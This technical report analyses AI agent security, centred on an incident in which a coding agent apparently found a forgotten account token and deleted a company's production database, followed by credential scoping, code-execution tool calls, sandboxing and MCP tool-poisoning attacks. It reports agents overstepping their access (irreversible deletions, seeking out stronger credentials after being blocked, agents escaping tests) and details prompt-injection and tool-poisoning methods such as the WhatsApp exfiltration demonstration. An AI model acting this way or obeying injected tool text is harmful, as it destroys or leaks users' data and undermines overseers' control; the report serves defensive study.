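In April 2026, a coding agent used a forgotten token on a developer's computer to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental businesses. Nobody had attacked the agent. The model wrote a valid request, the token was still valid, and the hosting company's server carried the request out. The intruder in the Cline case also used a leftover token, which staff had failed to revoke, to publish software in the company's name.

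### From fixed arguments to raw web requests

Model-generated API calls differ in how much of the request the model writes.

In the most restricted form, the model only fills in arguments for a tool that the developers have built. For example, a `restart_service` tool might take only the service's ID. The harness checks each call against a schema, a formal description of the permitted arguments, and rejects any call that doesn't fit. The model can't use this tool to delete anything, because the developers' code only restarts services.

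A free query lets the model write in a whole language, such as SQL for databases or GraphQL for web services. Railway, the hosting company PocketOS used, explains in its *Introduction to GraphQL* that the caller describes the data it wants and the server returns only that. For example, `query { me { name email } }` returns the account holder's name and email address. But GraphQL also has mutations, which change things, so the same interface accepts `mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "...") }`. The model doesn't have to know this operation beforehand, because anyone with a token can fetch the full list of operations from the API itself, according to Railway's *Public API* documentation.

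When the model writes a raw web request, it also chooses the server and the credential. A coding agent with a command line can usually do this, because the standard program `curl` can send any request to any address the network allows.

Suppose a hosting account has 20 services, four of them for testing, and the API offers 50 operations on each service.

| What the model may write | What sets the limit | Possible actions |
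|---|---|---|
| `restart_service` with one of four listed IDs | The schema | 4 |
| `restart_service` with any ID | A credential for the whole account | 20 |
| Any query | A credential for the test services only | 4 × 50 = 200 |
| Any query | A credential for the whole account | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
| Any web request | The network, and every credential the agent can read | The total for all those credentials |

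Limiting the credential's permissions removes 800 of the 1,000 possible actions without changing what the model may write. When the agent can send raw web requests, this works only if it can't find a broader credential elsewhere.

A fixed schema can also be too loose. Glama's *volume_delete* documents a tool in a third-party server for Railway that takes only one argument, the ID of the volume to delete. The schema accepts any string, so it allows the ID of a production volume as well as that of a test volume. A schema check confirms only that a request has the right form, so somebody still has to decide whether the agent may delete that volume.

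A model can combine these forms, and it can also write a program that makes many calls. The PocketOS agent needed only one raw web request, containing one GraphQL mutation, to delete the database.

### What happened at PocketOS

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. On Friday, April 24, an agent in the AI code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway.

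The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line program. The agent put the token into a `curl` command with the `volumeDelete` mutation and a volume's ID. That volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane.

The deletion also removed Railway's backups of the volume. Railway's *Backups* page lists the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that no longer had any record of them, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

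More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). PocketOS suffered an outage and days of emergency work, but not the permanent loss that the first headlines described.

### Where the founder and Railway disagree

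Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately. The two accounts differ mainly on tokens and backups.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could choose tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, or use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant applications limited access. Crane's token was the broadest kind, covering the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

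Crane was wrong about resources, since an August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already distinguished tokens for one team from tokens for a whole account. But the complaint about operations is partly justified. Railway's ordinary tokens restrict where the holder can act, and the documentation mentions no way to restrict one to managing domains. The deletion would have failed with a token for the staging environment. But if Crane had created a production token to manage the live site's domains, an agent might still have been able to use it to delete the production volume.

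Both accounts of the backups can be true, because Railway could use copies that Crane couldn't. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion cascaded to the volume's backups, which made them look unavailable to the customer, while Railway kept separate off-site copies in case of disasters.

Neither side disputes that the API lacked a safeguard that the dashboard had. In August 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour period for undoing deletions (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025), but this didn't apply to deletions through the API. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a production volume through the same mutation. The support request, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), describes deleting the wrong volume while trying to fix a conflict between two. A Railway employee answered that the API "bypasses this safeguard" and deletes permanently. The request doesn't mention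 an AI agent, so this looks like a human mistake.

### What rests only on the agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane and much of the press called this a confession.

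Railway's account independently supports the request, the token's scope and the deletion, but only the agent's text supports the guess about staging. A model asked about an earlier action generates a plausible explanation from the conversation, and that explanation may not match what caused the action. Crane later showed the rules file, the token file and the session log to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. The article cautions that a model's explanation may have "no causal relationship" to what happened, and recommends relying on session logs instead. A log can show the order of the agent's steps, though even a complete one may not show why the model took them.

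A staging-only token would have blocked the request whether the agent mistook production for staging or knew the difference and went ahead anyway, so the choice of controls doesn't depend on which happened.

The agent's explanation also includes a rule it said it had broken, which prohibits destructive *git* commands (commands that act on a code repository) unless the user asks for them. Deleting a disk through a web request is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. ServiceNow describes a broader ban on destructive commands in Crane's project rules. People who write such rules can rarely list every harmful action in advance, so they have to hope the model generalises from the examples.

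### Why the token's scope set the limit

The rules were text in the model's input. They made some actions less likely, but no software checked the agent's request against them before sending it. Railway's server never received the rules. It checked only that the token permitted the mutation, then deleted the volume.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines how insurers might reconstruct such losses, identifies two places where PocketOS's production boundary existed on paper but was not technically enforced. The agent could read a token with broad permissions, and a single call could delete both the data and its backups. The token's scope determined how much damage the agent could do. An account token reaches every workspace its owner can use, so the agent could have gone on to delete other volumes, which would have been considerably worse than what happened. With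 a token limited to staging, it could have deleted only test data.

Experiments with newer models suggest that written rules are still unreliable. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, each with a control that removed only the reported cause. Agents built on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. These situations had already gone wrong once, so agents would fail less often in ordinary work. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker.

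The researchers also tried adding text to the agents' input. Restating a rule left most of the harm in place. A warning after every tool result that named the specific hazard and its consequence worked much better, cutting harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such warnings can therefore help a lot when somebody already knows the hazard. At PocketOS, Crane didn't know that a token made for managing domains could delete a volume, so nobody could have written the warning.

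### Would predefined tools have prevented it?

Abdelwahab recommended connecting agents through Railway's MCP server instead of the raw API. Because the server offers only predefined tools, Abdelwahab wrote, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

The claim is partly right. According to Railway's current documentation, the remote server has no tool that deletes a volume. An agent that could reach Railway only through that server could not have sent the request that PocketOS's agent sent. If it connected through OAuth, it would also have held only a short-lived token for the projects the user had selected.

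But PocketOS's agent had a command line and could read a file containing an account token. Installing the MCP server would not have removed either. The agent could have found the server's tools inadequate, searched the disk and sent the same `curl` command. O'Reilly's *When an agent deletes the production database* makes the same point about giving an agent a limited token, and mentions a client whose agent also went looking for a stronger one.

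In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) report observing this behaviour in experiments. They gave agents restricted database accounts and left an administrator's credential in an application table. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, mostly after the database had blocked something they tried to do. In 288 trials of a task designed to tempt agents into this, none found the credential. Agents guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of those trials, but every attempt failed. These are small models, so the rates don't carry over to Claude or GPT, but the results illustrate how an access restriction can prompt an agent to search for a way around it.

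Predefined tools can also do damage. Railway's server has tools that delete a backup or reset a database password, and one called `railway-agent` that passes a request in plain English to another agent. Railway marks destructive tools so that the user's application can ask for confirmation, but an application may ignore the marks. A separate version of the server, which runs on the user's computer, does include a tool for removing volumes. That tool first returns a preview and then requires the argument `confirm: true`, which the model could write itself if the application doesn't ask the user first.

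Railway's default setup can also let an agent write its own API queries. It connects the agent to the MCP server through Railway's command-line program and reuses the user's login. According to Railway's documentation, the same program now has a `railway api` command that can search the list of operations and run any query or mutation the login permits. An agent with access to a command line could therefore bypass the predefined tools without finding a stray token.

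### Controls on the credential

The most direct fix would have been to keep the token where the model couldn't read it. A separate process of the kind McKerchar recommends can hold the token, and the agent can then run in a sandbox that contains nothing from the developer's computer except the project's files. O'Reilly notes that an agent with less access is also less useful.

Readable long-lived keys are common in agent software. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked.

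Short lifetimes reduce the risk from forgotten credentials. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one left over from an earlier job managing domains would have been useless to the agent. But the deletion took only nine seconds, and expiry doesn't prevent mistakes during the task the token was issued for. Only a narrow scope can limit the damage from those. Railway's OAuth permissions have viewer, member and admin levels for each project or workspace, so customers have some control over what an application can do and where. An agent that only diagnoses failed deployments should need no more than viewer access.

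Hiding a token from the model has to be combined with narrowing the token's permissions. A process that holds an account-wide token will send a mistaken deletion just as `curl` did, unless the process checks the request or the token doesn't permit the deletion.

### Controls at the affected system

The database or hosting service should make the final decision on each request, because it is the only component that every request must pass through. A harness can parse the model's queries and allow only certain operations, or look up which environment an ID belongs to before sending a deletion. These schema checks are sensible for requests that go through the harness, but they can't stop a request that the agent sends from a command line.

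Such checks are stronger when built from a short list of permitted operations than from a list of forbidden phrases. Wang and colleagues found that checks on the text of an action let some of the harm through when an attacker rephrased the action. A list of permitted operations avoids this problem because a reworded deletion is still not on the list.

Database permissions also have gaps. Kaya and colleagues tested the least-privilege settings that database vendors recommend, which mostly prevent an agent from dropping whole tables. The settings eliminated permanent loss of original data on Valkey and Kafka but barely reduced it on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, partly because agents could still delete individual rows. An application often needs to delete rows, in which case its developers have to restrict which rows the agent can touch or make sure they can restore them.

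Separate environments leave fewer decisions to the model. Replit's agent deleted a production database that its development work shared with the live site. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident, current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, the production rows stayed intact in all 15 sessions. The models were no more careful in the control, but the same action could not reach the production data.

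A development environment is separate from production only if its credentials can't reach production. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals for their coding agents while their development environments held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents dropped production tables. Both happened to be temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the company recorded no security incident. A different debugging task could have led an agent to drop a table that mattered.

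### Making deletion reversible

Within a week of the incident, Railway applied its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API as well (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone, such as approval by text message. O'Reilly objects that APIs exist for automation and that customers who want a person in the loop should build that step themselves. Delayed deletion largely avoids this disagreement, because scripts keep working and the owner has time to notice a mistake.

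A two-day delay before permanent deletion may be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the volume is permanently lost at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before the office opens at nine on Monday. PocketOS would have had time to recover its volume, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company that relies on the delay also needs an alert that reaches somebody at the weekend. A smaller drawback is that a deleted volume can still count towards the account's limit during the delay, which stopped one customer from redeploying a service (Anonymous, in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*).

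How much a mistake costs depends heavily on what the system keeps by default. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with out-of-the-box settings, agents caused permanent loss in 15% of trials on SQLite and in none of 432 on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. (In more than half of all the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy.)

The copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud together with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal snapshot. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both got their data back from copies that they hadn't arranged and couldn't have restored themselves. Companies can't count on such copies, but they can keep a backup under a separate account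 whose credentials no agent holds.

### When an attacker steers the query: Supabase

An undo period can't reverse a data leak like the one that the security company General Analysis demonstrated in 2025 with Supabase, a hosted database service that agents can query through an MCP server. In the scenario, which *6th July 2025* (Willison, 2025) summarises, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database with a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules about which rows each user may see.

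An attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for the agent. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), those instructions made the agent pull private data from the database and write it into a field that the attacker could read. As at PocketOS, the role permitted every query, but here the agent didn't have to search for a stronger credential. This server alone supplied the lethal trifecta, because the database held the attacker's text and the private data, and also gave the attacker a way to read that data.

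A role subject to row-level security could have stopped the agent from reading the private rows. A read-only credential would have stopped it from writing them into the ticket, although a web tool would have given it another way to send them out.

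## Programs written by the model: code execution with tools

The agent at PocketOS did its damage with one request. A model can also write a short program that makes many requests, passes the result of one to the next, and returns only a final answer. In September 2025, Varda and Pai introduced this technique for Cloudflare, a network and hosting company, in *Code Mode*. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described the same idea that November. Twenty days later, Anthropic added a version called programmatic tool calling to its developer platform, as *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) explains. OpenAI followed when it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, according to Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026).

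The companies adopted the technique mainly to save time and money. Its effects on security are mixed.

### One task in both forms

In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the task runs like this:

1. The harness puts the descriptions of all connected tools into the model's input.
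2. The model requests the document. The harness fetches it and adds the whole transcript to the model's input.
3. The model writes a request to update the sales record and copies out the whole transcript as one of the arguments.
4. The harness sends that request to Salesforce.

The transcript passes through the model twice. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a two-hour meeting. The model may also make mistakes when copying such a long text.

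With code execution, the harness presents each tool as a function in a programming language. The model looks up the two functions it needs and writes a program, which Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, reproduces. In simplified form:

```
const doc = await drive.getDocument({ id: "abc123" });
await salesforce.updateRecord({ id: "lead42", notes: doc.content });
```

The program runs in a sandbox. Each function call goes to the harness, which contacts Google or Salesforce and returns the result to the program. The transcript passes from the first line to the second without entering the model's input. The model receives only what the program prints, such as the word "done".

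### How many tokens it saves

The published savings range from 99.9% to below zero, depending on what the companies compared. The largest figure comes from Carey's *Code Mode*, which described a new Cloudflare server in early 2026. The most useful figures are in *Programmatic tool calling*, Anthropic's current documentation for its version.

| Comparison | Source | Effect of using programs |
|---|---|---|
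| Descriptions of Cloudflare's entire API | Carey | 1.17 million tokens down to about 1,000 (99.9%) |
| The transcript task, with many tools connected | Anthropic | 150,000 tokens down to 2,000 (98.7%) |
| Complex research tasks, on average | Anthropic | 43,588 tokens down to 27,297 (37%) |
| Project-management benchmark with 75 tools | Anthropic | About 38% fewer billed input tokens |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Anthropic | Typically 20% to 40% fewer tokens |
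| Airline, retail and telecom tasks, one or two calls per turn | Anthropic | About 8% higher cost |

The two largest savings come mostly from leaving out tool descriptions that the model doesn't need. A team can get much of that saving without running generated code. Anthropic's separate tool-search feature, which loads descriptions only when the model looks for them, cuts their token use by about 85%.

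Programs help most when they can reduce a large amount of data to a short result. In another of Anthropic's examples, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. A program fetches more than 2,000 expense lines, adds them up and prints the names of the two or three who did. In the customer-service tasks, the model has to read each result before it can choose the next step, so a program saves nothing and adds overhead.

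### What stays out of the model's input

Suppose the meeting transcript contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. With ordinary calls, the model reads that instruction just before it chooses its next step, whereas in the two-line program it has chosen the next step before the program opens the transcript. While the program runs, the agent behaves like a scripted integration, except that the model has only just written the script.

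This protection ends as soon as the text reaches a model. If the user also wants a summary, the program has to return the transcript to the model, which may then follow the hidden instruction. Even without a summary, the instruction is now in the Salesforce record, where another agent may read it later. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's own agent started from a record like that.

Writing a program gives no protection if the model has already read something malicious. The program can then carry out the whole attack in two lines, and the model won't see any intermediate result that might make it reconsider.

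Generated code also creates new openings for attackers. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on ten MCP servers and found that programs used fewer tokens and finished sooner but greatly enlarged the attack surface. It lists 16 classes of attack. Some exploit the repair loop, in which the model reads a failed program's error message and writes a new version. These attacks are possible because an attacker who controls a tool may also control its error messages. Anthropic warns of a related danger, that a tool's result may contain code, which a carelessly written program might execute instead of treating as data.

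Keeping data away from the model can also protect privacy. Anthropic suggests that the harness replace customers' email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them, then restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool. The same mechanism could enforce rules about where each kind of data may go, and researchers have built systems that track data through a whole program to do this. But the provider may still store data that never enters the model's input. Anthropic, for example, keeps the contents of its code containers for up to 30 days.

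### Where the credentials sit

In Cloudflare's design, the program receives an object with a fixed set of functions, and the harness outside the sandbox adds the API key to each request. Because the program never holds the key, Varda and Pai conclude that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys."

That is true of the keys the harness holds, as long as no function returns one. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns*, published the following year, tells developers not to expose credentials through tool results or API documents. But hiding a key doesn't limit what it can be used for, so its scope matters as much here as it did at PocketOS.

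### What a check of the program can miss

A reviewer can read a whole program before any of it runs. With ordinary calls, a reviewer who sees a request to open a document can't know what the model will do with it next. The transcript program shows both steps at once, and a checker could reject any program that reads from Drive and then sends an email. Felendler and colleagues recommend checking the code before it runs, running it in a container, and checking the results afterwards.

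However, the text of a program doesn't show everything it will do. Take this one, which is supposed to delete projects that nobody has used since a cutoff date:

```
for (const p of await projects.list()) {
  if (p.lastActive < cutoff) await projects.delete(p.id);
}
```

The program contains a single delete call, but that call may run three or 3,000 times, depending on the list. It also has a bug because JavaScript treats an empty date stored as `null` as zero in this comparison, so the program would delete every project with no recorded activity, including one that a colleague created this morning. At 50 milliseconds per call, it could delete 180 projects in nine seconds, the time PocketOS's agent took to delete one volume.

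A model making ordinary tool calls could also misread an empty date. But it runs again after each result or batch of results, which gives the model or a person watching a chance to notice that something is wrong.

If the harness requests approval only once, when the model submits the program, a single click approves every deletion in it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore advises developers to use direct calls by default for writes and actions that need approval, and to keep programs for tasks such as filtering, joining and ranking results.

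For a large batch of changes, a sensible compromise is to let a program gather the data and return a list of proposed changes. The user approves that exact list, and ordinary code applies it. The user would see 180 project names instead of one line containing `delete` and have a fair chance of spotting the new project.

### Two tools for 2,500 operations

Cloudflare's server gives a model only two tools, `search` and `execute`. The model writes code to search a description of Cloudflare's API, picks the operations it needs, and writes another program to call them. The API has more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), which control everything from domain names to firewalls.

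The number of tools this agent has doesn't show how much it can reach. That depends almost entirely on its credential, which Cloudflare limits to the permissions the user selects when connecting. The agent's reach can also grow without any visible change to its tools. When Cloudflare adds a product, the same two tools can find and call it, which Carey presents as an advantage. A company therefore can't rely on new tool names to alert it to new abilities.

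The design also affects any rules in the user's own application, such as "ask before deleting a project". Cloudflare offers portals that combine several MCP servers behind one address. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) states that code mode is on by default for all portals. When it is active, the portal gives the application one tool, `code`, in place of all the servers' tools. A rule that depends on the tool name `delete_project` would never be triggered, and a user who chooses "always allow" for `code` allows every tool that it can call.

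Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) recommends this thin design only for services with hundreds of distinct operations. For smaller services, it recommends a few tools built around what users want to do, such as one that turns a discussion thread into an issue. These tools are also safer because a developer can read and test each one in advance.

### The sandbox and its exits

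A generated program should run where it can do little by itself, because nobody has reviewed it. Cloudflare runs these programs in isolates, which are small, separate instances of the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. By default, these programs can't open network connections. OpenAI's version also runs each program in a fresh isolate, with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to install packages or start other programs.

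An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, so a company can create one for each program and then throw it away. Containers, the more common kind of sandbox, take hundreds of milliseconds. Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* warns that this delay tempts developers to reuse a container for several tasks, which weakens the separation between those tasks. It also acknowledges that security bugs are more common in the JavaScript engine that runs isolates than in the software that separates virtual machines, so Cloudflare puts a second sandbox around the first and installs security patches within hours.

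With the network closed, a program can reach the outside only through the functions developers give it. Varda and colleagues prefer this to filtering web requests, because a filter has to interpret every header and parameter to decide whether a request is safe. With functions, developers could, for example, write one that reads a chat room's history and another that posts messages, then make the agent read-only by leaving out the posting function.

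Each function that a program can call still needs a review. The original Code Mode announcement describes a sandbox "totally isolated from the Internet", but its example includes a function that fetches any web address. A program could use that function to leak private data by including it in the address, as EchoLeak did through the Teams service.

### Limits on time and calls

Limits can stop a faulty loop early. Cloudflare's *Custom limits* lets developers cap the processor time and outgoing requests for each run, and a program that hits either limit stops with an error. Its sample settings are 10 milliseconds and five requests. If each function call counts as one request, the faulty program above would list the projects, delete four and stop.

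The same cap would break the travel-budget check, which needs at least 20 harmless reads. A single limit on all requests is therefore either too strict for reads or too loose for deletions. Counting calls to each function separately would be better, because the harness could then allow, for instance, 500 reads but only five deletions in one run.

Time limits can also cause errors. In Anthropic's version, a function call fails if no result arrives within about four minutes, and Claude typically tries again. If the first call was a slow but successful payment, the second could pay the supplier again. OpenAI advises developers to make functions idempotent where possible, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. A payment function can do this by refusing an invoice number it has already paid.

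### Checks on each call

In its guidance on these servers, Cloudflare states that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals inside the function that performs the action. OpenAI similarly recommends checking the arguments and permissions of every call, even when the call comes from a program running on OpenAI's own servers.

The harness can do this because, in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions, the program pauses when it calls one of the developer's functions, and the developer's application runs the function and returns the result. The application can therefore allow four deletions and refuse the fifth. It also has to check that the arguments have the right form, because Anthropic's strict mode for tool schemas doesn't work with programmatic calls.

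Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a more elaborate system that can ask for approval in the middle of a program. The runtime intercepts each call before it takes effect. If the function requires approval, the runtime stops the program and can show the user the function's name and its actual arguments. Once the user approves, the runtime restarts the program from the beginning. Calls that have already finished return their recorded results instead of running again, and the approved call then runs. If the program makes different calls the second time, the runtime ends it with an error.

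This stops one click from approving everything, but 180 deletions would now produce 180 approval requests, and few people would read them all. Refusing a call doesn't undo the earlier ones. To make them reversible, the developer has to supply an undo function for each action, as Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* does for an agent that writes notes. A rollback works backwards through the finished calls and skips any without an undo function, such as an email already sent. The runtime can mark a run as rolled back after undoing only one of its calls, so users should check the log before assuming that every call was undone.

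### Controls beneath the agent

In August 2026, NVIDIA made a more general argument about where such checks belong. It distinguishes behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. Prompts, the model's training and the harness's logic are behavioural controls, while isolation, identity, credentials and enforced policy are infrastructure controls.

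NVIDIA gives two reasons for not relying on the harness to enforce rules. Some harnesses let users replace core parts with plugins, and software designed to be modified can't reliably enforce rules against its own modification. Harness rules also contain assumptions about how models behave, which go out of date as models improve. NVIDIA wants the harness itself to start inside a secure runtime, along with its plugins, tools and MCP processes. Any agent the harness launches would get a runtime with limits the agent cannot exceed. Warning signs, such as an unusual pattern of calls, could reduce an agent's access but never increase it.

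By this standard, a code sandbox is only a partial answer, because it confines only the programs that the harness sends to it. An agent that also has an ordinary command line can do the same work outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's post says that a control the agent can decline to use "is not an effective security control." Code Mode meets the standard only if the model has no other way to act, or if its other actions go through the same checks.

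NVIDIA develops a runtime of this kind, OpenShell, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the PocketOS case supports the argument, because the written rules failed there and a narrower token would have worked. But a secure runtime would not have stopped the invoice agent from renewing a subscription if the payment was within policy. NVIDIA accepts that policies can be wrong and that behavioural controls are still necessary.

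Infrastructure can also work differently from how its owners believe it does. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems, so teams must verify isolation. A team can start with a harmless program that runs in the sandbox and tries to open an outside connection, read a file on the host and call a function it wasn't given. All three attempts should fail, and the team should repeat the test whenever somebody changes the sandbox's settings or adds a function.

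## Tools discovered at run time: a malicious server beside a trusted one

A team can't retest its sandbox for a new function it doesn't know about. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), another company's server can add or rewrite a tool while the system is running, and the new description may reach the model before any person reads it.

In April 2025, researchers used a rewritten tool description to steal WhatsApp messages. The malicious server that supplied the description had no access to WhatsApp. Instead, the description manipulated the model into using a trusted server, which did have access, to send the messages to the attacker.

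### How discovery works

An application discovers tools in five steps:

1. A user or administrator adds a server to the application's settings.
2. The application sends the server a `tools/list` request.
3. The server returns each tool's name, description and parameters, sometimes with hints such as "read-only".
4. The application puts this text into the model's input, usually together with the lists from every other connected server.
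5. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request to the server that offers it.

*MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes tool discovery at run time as the main difference between MCP and other ways of connecting tools.

A tool can influence the model without running, because its description enters the model's input at step 4. A normal description might read "returns the forecast for a city", but a malicious one can add instructions for using another server's tools. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a version that stays inactive until certain words appear in the conversation, then makes the model forward everything said so far.

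Designers can't list the possible tool combinations in advance, since they don't know which servers a user will connect. A list made on the day of approval can also go out of date because a server's tools may change over time, according to the Model Context Protocol's documentation on tools. Under that documentation, the server "should" notify applications that have subscribed to notices of changes, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A malicious server can send no notice, so an application has to fetch the list again and compare it with the earlier one to detect changes.

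The current version of the protocol, published on July 28, 2026, forbids a server from giving different tool lists to different connections, although the list may still depend on the caller's permissions. Auditors can test for this, because two requests made at the same moment with the same permissions should return the same tools. The rule doesn't prevent a malicious server from breaking it, or from changing the list for everyone later.

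### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two servers. An honest WhatsApp server could list the user's chats and send messages. The attacker's server offered one tool, which returned a random fact of the day. The attack ran as follows:

1. On its first launch, the attacker's server described the fact tool truthfully, and the user approved it.
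2. On its second launch, the server supplied a different description under the same name. The application did not notify the user of the change.
3. The new description contained false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. Under these rules, the model had to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's and include the user's chat history.
4. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the model called the WhatsApp server's sending tool with the altered number and text.

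The attacker needed only the fact tool's description, provided the chat history was already in the model's input, for example because the user had asked about recent chats. The model never had to call the tool, and the two servers never communicated. The stolen messages left through WhatsApp, so a firewall would have detected only ordinary WhatsApp traffic.

The fact tool opened no private data and sent nothing, so a reviewer who graded it by what it did would have passed it. It would also have looked harmless in the survey of 12,230 MCP tools. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the tool's description was the untrustworthy input [A], while the WhatsApp server supplied the private data [B] and the ability to communicate [C].

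The user could have stopped the attack, because Cursor and Claude Desktop, the applications Invariant Labs discusses, both required confirmation before each call. But the confirmation was a weak control because the screen hid part of what the user was approving. It showed only the start of the message, so the user had to scroll sideways to find the stolen text. It also showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people could match to a contact.

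In another experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, the agent read it while listing chats, and the user's contacts leaked. This attack was slightly harder to carry out, and the researchers suggest that models may treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how developers train them to rank instructions. If so, an attacker gains more from controlling a description than from sending a malicious message. Invariant Labs gave no success rates for either experiment, and the models are from early 2025.

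### A weather server and a bank account

Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, tested a cruder design in which the attacker's server handled the stolen data itself, unlike in the WhatsApp case. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from MCP's official documentation. The code created a prompt template (a ready-made request that a server can offer to users) and a tool that posted data to a free web service. The template presented the user's bank balance as useful for budget-conscious weather advice, such as whether to take a taxi in the rain.

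One of the researchers connected Claude Desktop to this server and to another server with access to their own Monzo bank account. When the researcher used the template, the agent found the bank server's balance tool and called it. It then sent the balance, the user's location and the time to the web service. The set-up took less than two hours and cost nothing.

The experiment shows that such an attack takes little skill, but not how often it would succeed. The only victim was a researcher who knew about the attack and approved every step. The last step required permission for a weather service to send data to an outside address, and Croce and South accept that a careful user might refuse. The attack also needed a valid bank login, which lasted only 30 hours.

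Croce and South write that each new server expands the attack surface exponentially, which is true of the number of possible sets of servers, since it doubles each time. But an attack like theirs needs just one malicious server and one victim, and ten servers form 45 pairs. The greater concern for users is that one malicious server among ten can target the other nine.

### An honest server with too much access

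An attacker could exploit GitHub's official MCP server without a malicious server beside it, because it had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The attacker could put instructions in a public issue and wait for somebody's agent to read it.

According to the NSA's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), so much was at risk because users gave the server blanket permission to act for them, which could cover reading and writing in all their repositories. The agency writes that this let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public repositories. This understates the problem, because the same thing could happen with tools working exactly as GitHub intended.

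A token limited to one public repository would have left nothing private to steal. GitHub's server also has a read-only mode, which would have stopped it from publishing what it read. About 17% of users turn this mode on, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations.

### The NSA's findings and advice

The NSA concluded that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. The protocol left many decisions to the people who build servers and applications, and they often chose badly or not at all. Many implementations had no authentication, and those that had it often didn't distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. The protocol set no mandatory rules for expiring or revoking tokens. Many implementations kept minimal logs or none.

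The agency found that once a user has connected a server, the server can often gain new abilities or access to new data without further consent. Invariant Labs exploited this weakness. The agency summarises the WhatsApp demonstration as a leak without the user's notice or approval, which goes a little further than the original account, in which the user saw a misleading confirmation screen.

The guidance recommends a long list of controls:

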